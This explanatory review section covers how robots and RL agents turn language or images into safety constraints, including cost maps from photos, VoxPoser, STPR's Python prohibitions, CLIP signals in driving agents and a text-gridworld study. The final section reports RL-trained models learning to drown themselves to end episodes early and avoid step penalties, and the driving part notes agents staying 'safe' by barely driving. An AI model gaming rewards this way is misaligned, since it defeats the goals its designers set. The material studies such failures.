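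The wording in Goal is less literal, and 36 of the 86 sentences refer to the blue circles only through metaphors, such as "Do not walk where the sky sleeps." Pretraining on text alone could not establish for certain that this refers to a flat blue circle in a simulator. The language model would have to combine the metaphor with information about the objects in the simulator, so these sentences test grounding as well as wording. Wang and colleagues report only combined results for the plain and metaphorical sentences, which don't show how well SMALL handled the metaphors.

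For every sentence, both the encoder and the judge receive information about the scene through a hand-coded text descriptor. Because this descriptor is brittle, Wang and colleagues suggest replacing it with a model that learns to connect images and other sensor data to language.

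## 2022–2026: Finding the hazard in images and sensor data

In the HazardWorld grid, POLCO and TTCT received number codes for the objects around the agent, while PPO-CP and SMALL relied on sentences from a hand-written descriptor. A robot with a camera has neither, so some part of its system has to find the vase before a rule about vases can have any effect.

### A cost map from a photograph

Sharma, Sundaralingam and colleagues (2022), in *Correcting Robot Plans with Natural Language Feedback*, built a system that lets people correct a robot arm in words. The arm's planner moves toward lower cost, and in 6.4% of simulated tasks it got stuck before reaching its goal. A person can then type a sentence such as "go to the left of the bleach." A neural network turns the sentence and an image taken from above into two grids. One is a cost map C, with a value for every position, and the other is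 a mask M, which marks where those values apply:

C_L = C · M

The planner adds C_L to its existing cost. For a rule such as "stay away from the mustard," the mask is 1 everywhere and the extra cost always applies. For an intermediate goal, the mask marks a path, and the planner ignores its original goal until the arm has followed that path.

As in HazardWorld, the interpreter produces a map and a separate component acts on it, but there is no budget and the cost varies with distance. For "stay away," the correct cost at a position s is −‖s − c‖, where c is the object's center, so the cost is highest at the object and falls as the arm moves away. The simulator supplies c when it generates the training maps, much as it supplied the correct masks for POLCO, but at test time the network has to find the object in the image.

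Two networks process the input. A frozen copy of CLIP turns the image and the sentence into vectors of 512 numbers each. A U-Net, which compresses an image and then expands the result into a full-size map, processes the image in more detail and combines it with CLIP's vectors. Only the U-Net learns from the robot data. Sharma and colleagues removed parts of the system and measured how often the arm reached a goal that it knew only from the sentence:

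| Version | Success, all sentences | Success, sentences that mention an object |
|---|---|---|
| No sentence | 4% | 0% |
| No image | 33% | 0% |
| Image through CLIP only | 33% | 0% |
| No mask | 58% | 37% |
| Full system | 69% | 52% |

The arm did no better with CLIP as its only source of information about the image than with no image. It could follow "go left" but never found an object. CLIP's vector may encode that a picture contains a mustard bottle, but not the bottle's location precisely enough. A network trained on more than 100 simulated scenes might have extracted more from the vector, but here the arm had to get object locations from the U-Net.

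### New words and new objects

The system had trained in simulation on four objects: a cracker box, a bleach bottle, a can of Spam and a mustard bottle. Sharma and colleagues then tested it on a real arm and changed one thing at a time:

| What was new | Successes |
|---|---|
| Wording, including synonyms for the four objects | 17 of 20 |
| The object named in the sentence | 4 of 10 |
| Other objects in the background | 15 of 15 |
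| The orientation of known objects | 14 of 15 |

This is an unusually direct comparison of reading and grounding, because every test used the same system and robot. New wordings caused few failures, and new arrangements of familiar objects caused almost none. The arm did badly when it had to find a new kind of object, such as a banana, a book or a screwdriver. CLIP's pretraining almost certainly included bananas and the word "banana", so vocabulary probably wasn't the cause. The U-Net had never learned to locate a banana. The samples are small, though, and each new object changed both the noun in the sentence and the appearance of the target.

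The results for individual phrases also suggest that misreading was not the cause of the failures. Goals to the "left of" an object had a success rate of 82% when the path was short and 12% when it was long. Because the wording was the same, the failures on long paths must come from drawing the map or following it. Sharma and colleagues report 95% success for "stay away," but they define success as ending within 20 pixels of a goal, which is a poor measure of how far the arm stayed from the object.

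With one sentence of correction, the planner completed 81% of the tasks it had previously failed, and a second sentence raised this to 93%. But when a scene contained two objects of the same kind, the network drew a path to each.

### Code that calls an object detector

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *VoxPoser*, avoided training a map network for each robot by combining models that already existed. Their system handles an instruction such as "open the top drawer and watch out for the vase" in these steps:

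1. GPT-4 writes a short Python program based on the instruction. It does not process the image.
2. The program passes the word "vase" to OWL-ViT, a detector that accepts free text and draws a box around the matching object.
3. Another model, Segment Anything, traces the object's outline, and a depth camera supplies its position in space.
4. The program fills a 3D grid of 100 × 100 × 100 cells with values that attract the robot's hand to the drawer handle and repel it from the vase.
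5. A planner searches for a good path through the grid and repeats the search five times a second as objects move.

GPT-4 therefore interprets the wording, while the detector finds the vase. The program can stay the same when the scene changes because it looks up the vase's position again each time.

The repulsion discourages routes near the vase but doesn't rule them out. The planner gives the target twice the weight of the things to avoid, so an attractive enough route can pass close to the vase. As with a fixed penalty in reinforcement learning, the weights don't show how close the hand will come.

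On a real arm, VoxPoser completed 88% of 50 trials across five household tasks, and 70% when people disturbed the scene. In the task that combined moving with avoiding something, it succeeded in nine of ten undisturbed trials. Huang and colleagues also compared it in simulation with a U-Net modeled on Sharma and colleagues' system and with GPT-4 choosing from a fixed list of movements. These are the success rates on tasks with spatial constraints, where "details" means the objects and positions that fill the gaps in a template:

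| What was new | U-Net | GPT-4 with fixed movements | VoxPoser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.8% | 43.8% | 77.5% |
| Details | 3.8% | 25.0% | 58.8% |
| Details and instructions | 0.0% | 25.0% | 76.7% |

The U-Net failed almost completely outside its training data, while VoxPoser did about as well on new instructions as on familiar ones. For VoxPoser's GPT-4, however, "new" means only that the instruction wasn't among the few examples in the prompt, and GPT-4's pretraining had covered far more language than any of these templates. The U-Net's scores of zero may also partly reflect how Huang and colleagues trained their version, since Sharma and colleagues' own system handled 17 of 20 new wordings.

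Huang and colleagues then sorted the failures by cause, using the simulator's true object positions and physics as a reference. VoxPoser, which uses a large language model to interpret instructions, made fewer errors than the other two systems in specifying what the robot should do. Most of its errors on the real arm came from perception. The detector was sensitive to objects' initial poses and was less reliable with parts of objects.

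### Prohibitions as Python functions

*Don't Do That!* (Seffo, Djuhera and colleagues, 2025) also uses code, but it turns each prohibition into a strict yes-or-no test. Its system, STPR (Safe Trajectory Planning with Restrictions), uses a language model, usually Llama-3.1-70B, to write a function that takes a point's coordinates and returns True if the robot must not go there.

In one scenario, a cleaning robot has to keep away from the heat of a fireplace. The prompt gives the fireplace's coordinates, the strength of the heat, how quickly it fades and a safe distance of 0.5. It also tells the model to treat the heat as a hemisphere. A simplified function that uses only the distance could look like this:

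```
def is_forbidden(x, y, z):
    distance = ((x - 0.5)**2 + (y - 1.10)**2 + z**2) ** 0.5
    return z >= 0 and distance < 0.5
```

STPR samples points inside the forbidden region and treats them as obstacles. A standard search algorithm, A* or RRT*, then looks for a path around them. If the forbidden region blocks every route, A* can show that no path exists on its grid, whereas VoxPoser's planner has no cost limit above which it must reject a path.

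The language model never has to find the fireplace, as a list of the jobs shows:

| Job | Who or what does it |
|---|---|
| Turn the prohibition into a test | The language model |
| Locate the fireplace | The person who writes the prompt |
| Locate walls and furniture | A program that reads the simulator's environment file |
| Find a permitted path | The search algorithm |

The coordinates in the prompt serve the same purpose as PPO-CP's scene descriptor. Seffo and colleagues suggest that an object-recognition network could supply these coordinates outside a simulator, but they did not test one. In their experiments, the robot's sensors did not help it obey the prohibitions.

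This was a deliberate and reasonable choice, because a camera cannot show heat, a hole under a carpet or the area that a security camera covers. A person's warning may be the only source of information about such hazards, even for a robot with better vision. But someone who warns a robot about a fireplace will rarely know that it stands at x = 0.5 and y = 1.10, so a practical system would still have to connect the word "fireplace" to a place.

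The tests covered four scenarios, with ten runs of each. Seffo and colleagues compared STPR with two OpenAI models that planned a path directly from a labeled picture of the house:

| Scenario | Correct response | STPR | GPT-4o | o3-mini-high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out of a security camera's view | Report that no path exists | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Avoid a hidden hole | Go around it | 100% | 100% | 100% |
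| Keep out of the kitchen if an animal is there | Report that no path exists | 100% | 0% | 10% |
| Avoid a fireplace's heat | Take a detour | 100% | 0% | 10% |

STPR had two advantages in this comparison. It leaves the path to a search algorithm, and it receives positions as numbers, while the OpenAI models had to work from a picture. Giving those models the same coordinates would have shown how much each advantage contributed. Both OpenAI models are also much less capable than those of late 2026.

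Every scenario had a single prompt, so STPR's perfect score does not measure how well it handles new wordings. Seffo and colleagues found that each language model solved a given scenario either every time or never, so the 40 runs amount to little more than four separate tests. The smallest model they tried, Llama-3.1-1B, failed all four. The prompts also supply some of the interpretation by specifying the hemisphere and labeling the animal as dangerous.

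A correct function can still lead to a violation. When STPR sampled 100 points instead of 1,000, it returned invalid paths in the camera and fireplace scenarios, presumably because the robot could pass between the points. The sentence and the coordinates were unchanged, so neither reading the sentence nor detecting the objects caused the error.

Seffo and colleagues also adapted VoxPoser to the four scenarios, and it complied only with the rule about the hole. In the kitchen, it detected the animal, a raccoon, and marked it as an obstacle, but then planned a path through the room. The rule made the whole kitchen forbidden, but a detector can only outline the animal. This is a limit of object detection but not necessarily of VoxPoser, because the adapted version only extracted object names from the sentence. It left out the generated programs, which might have drawn a margin around the fireplace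 or closed off the room.

### CLIP scores in a driving agent's training

A pretrained image model might also recognize danger directly, without a detector or a list of coordinates. In September 2026, Tetteh and Fleming tested this idea in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* by adding scores from a frozen CLIP model to the training of driving agents.

Most of the evidence comes from MetaDrive, a driving simulator. The agent's policy receives 259 numbers about the car and its surroundings, but no images. During training, CLIP compares every fourth image of the scene with four sentences about good driving and four about danger, such as "the car is about to crash into another vehicle." This tests whether CLIP can connect a familiar description of danger with what is on the road. It doesn't test new rules, because the sentences stay fixed.

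The average similarity to the good descriptions, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, gives a score p, which increases the reward:

r′ = r + 0.1 · κ · p

The gate κ, also between 0 and 1, is meant to shrink this bonus when CLIP hardly distinguishes the good descriptions from the bad ones. The similarity to the danger descriptions gives a second score, n. Tetteh and Fleming average it over each round of 20,000 steps and add it to the quantity that adjusts the Lagrange multiplier:

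(C − h) + 0.01 · (n̄ − 0.5)

C is the true average cost, which the simulator still supplies, and h is a budget of 25. CLIP therefore adds to the ground-truth cost, whereas the predicted costs in PPO-CP replace it.

The danger score had almost no influence on the multiplier. When Tetteh and Fleming examined the update in a racing task, n̄ was 0.624, so the added term was about 0.001, while the gap between cost and budget was typically about 15. Across 189 training runs, removing the term would have changed the multiplier by less than 0.0004. A larger weight would not have produced an early warning either, because averaging over 20,000 steps removes the information about when the score rose. Any effect on safety must have come almost entirely from the reward bonus.

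### Fewer catastrophes in heavy traffic, more in light traffic

Tetteh and Fleming call an episode a catastrophe if its cost exceeds 100, four times the budget. They trained several agents from different random seeds in each setting, both with CLIP and with plain PPO-Lagrangian, and tested each agent for 50 episodes:

| MetaDrive setting | Traffic density | Seeds per method | Catastrophes, plain | Catastrophes, with CLIP | 95% interval for the change, in points |
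|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.10 | 3 | 14.0% | 32.7% | +5.3 to +35.3 |
| Medium | 0.20 | 5 | 26.0% | 28.0% | −8.8 to +14.0 |
| Hard | 0.35 | 10 | 31.6% | 19.4% | −21.8 to −3.2 |

With CLIP, nine of the ten seeds had fewer catastrophes in the hard setting, but all three seeds had more in the easy setting. The maps also grow from three road blocks to seven, so traffic alone may not explain the reversal. In a separate simulator where a car drives to a goal among puddles, the rates were 13.2% without CLIP and 12.7% with it.

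The improvement in heavy traffic is less secure than its interval suggests. With CLIP, 28.6% of the episodes had no cost and very little reward, compared with 5.2% without it. In these episodes, most of which came from two of the ten seeds, the cars may have stayed safe mainly by hardly driving. Tetteh and Fleming also happened to train a second set of CLIP agents with the same settings, five for each traffic level. Their catastrophe rate was 27.6% in heavy traffic, only four percentage points below plain PPO-Lagrangian, and 25.2% in light traffic, eleven points above it. The second set therefore supports the harm in light traffic more strongly than the benefit in heavy traffic, although the plain PPO-Lagrangian result for light traffic comes from just three agents.

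The agents were probably not responding to danger that CLIP had detected. When Tetteh and Fleming replaced the eight sentences with the generic pair "the car is driving safely" and "the car is in an unsafe situation," the rate was 22.2% in the hard setting and 26.0% in the easy one. A third set of sentences gave 20.4% and 23.3%, so the wording hardly mattered. The gate was also almost fully open, with typical values between 0.86 and 0.98 in sampled MetaDrive videos. If p was nearly constant as well, the agents were receiving a small bonus for every step, which could encourage a car to stay on the road without going anywhere. Training with a constant bonus would test this explanation, but the published comparisons do not isolate the bonus.

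None of these results measure performance on new maps, because the test procedure converts every requested scenario number into one from the pool of 10,000 training scenarios. Tetteh and Fleming did not record which of these scenarios each agent had encountered, so they describe all the MetaDrive results as in-distribution.

### No warning in the 40 steps before a collision

Tetteh and Fleming tested whether CLIP's scores predict collisions on a simulated race track with 200 barriers. They recorded 180 episodes from agents trained with CLIP and 180 from agents trained without it. For each moment without contact, they checked whether a collision followed within 1, 3, 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps (40 steps last 1.6 seconds).

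They measured this by AUC, where guessing gives 0.5 and a value above 0.5 means the score tends to be higher before a collision. All 96 combined results for CLIP's scores and the gate fell between 0.149 and 0.497, so none of the signals rose before a collision. Even the number of steps since the episode began predicted collisions better, with an AUC of 0.512 to 0.614.

A score that reliably fell before collisions could also serve as a warning. But once Tetteh and Fleming adjusted for differences between episodes, the reversed gate reached at most 0.519 for the agents trained with CLIP, which is close to chance. The danger score's standard deviation was only about 1% of its average, even though one of the four danger sentences was "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier."

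CLIP compresses the whole image into one vector, and Sharma and colleagues' robot arm could not find an object from that kind of summary. Whether a car will hit a barrier depends on small differences in position and on its speed, which a single image does not show. The sentences about safe and dangerous driving also both describe a car on a road, so CLIP may give them similar scores.

None of the agents that Tetteh and Fleming evaluated on the track completed any of its seven stages, so the recordings show poor driving, and a lower cost there is largely due to a shorter distance traveled. They also did not measure lead time in MetaDrive, where the catastrophe rates changed. Replacing CLIP with a larger version or with Qwen2-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images, did not detectably reduce cost on the track, but those comparisons changed other settings too.

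### One column short of the gap

Position can be difficult even without a camera. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, published in June 2026, gave language models small gridworlds as text, with one character per cell. In one task, lava lies between the agent and the goal. A simplified version looks like this, with A for the agent, L for lava and G for the goal:

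```
#########
#  LLL G#
#    A  #
#       #
#########
```

An agent below the last lava cell has to move right before it moves up. In one published episode, GPT-5-mini went below the lava and headed right, but its reasoning then placed it "directly underneath the clear gap to the right of the lava" when it was still one cell short. It moved up into the lava, which ended the episode. In another episode, it moved up only after passing the lava and reached the goal in ten steps.

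This is purely a grounding error. The model correctly interpreted L as lava to go around, but it misidentified the column it was in. A language model receives the grid as one long sequence, where the cell directly above the agent is a whole row of characters away, so checking that cell requires counting.

Çağatan and Zhao report average rewards over 100 episodes and five random seeds, but not how often the models touched lava or miscounted. The successful episode earned 40 points and the failed one −55. If every episode ended in one of these two ways, the averages would imply roughly these success rates:

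| Model | Average reward | Implied success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | −34.9 | 21% |
| GPT-5-mini | −34.1 | 22% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −54.7 | Close to 0% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | −6.5 | 51% |

Some failures will have had other causes. The prompt listed the possible moves but did not mention lava, the goal or any rule, so the models had to infer the task from the letters. The results don't show, then, how well a model would obey "Don't step on lava." They also don't measure the effect of a new layout, although the task is called Distributional Shift. The name comes from an older benchmark in which agents were trained on one arrangement of lava and tested on another, whereas these four models had no training on the task.

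Çağatan and Zhao trained four smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning. All four began with strongly negative rewards on the lava task but learned to succeed at it. On another map, an island surrounded by water, the smaller of these models learned to walk into the water because they mistook it for the goal. Training reinforced this mistake because drowning ended the episode quickly, which avoided the small penalty for each further step. Only one 14-billion-parameter run learned to reach the real goal reliably.

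The study tested only models from 2025 or earlier, not the stronger ones released in 2026. The gap between the two Qwen3 versions suggests that longer reasoning reduces such errors, but even the better version seems to have failed about half the time. An agent that can run code can use a simpler method, a short program that looks up the character above the agent, instead of counting columns in prose.
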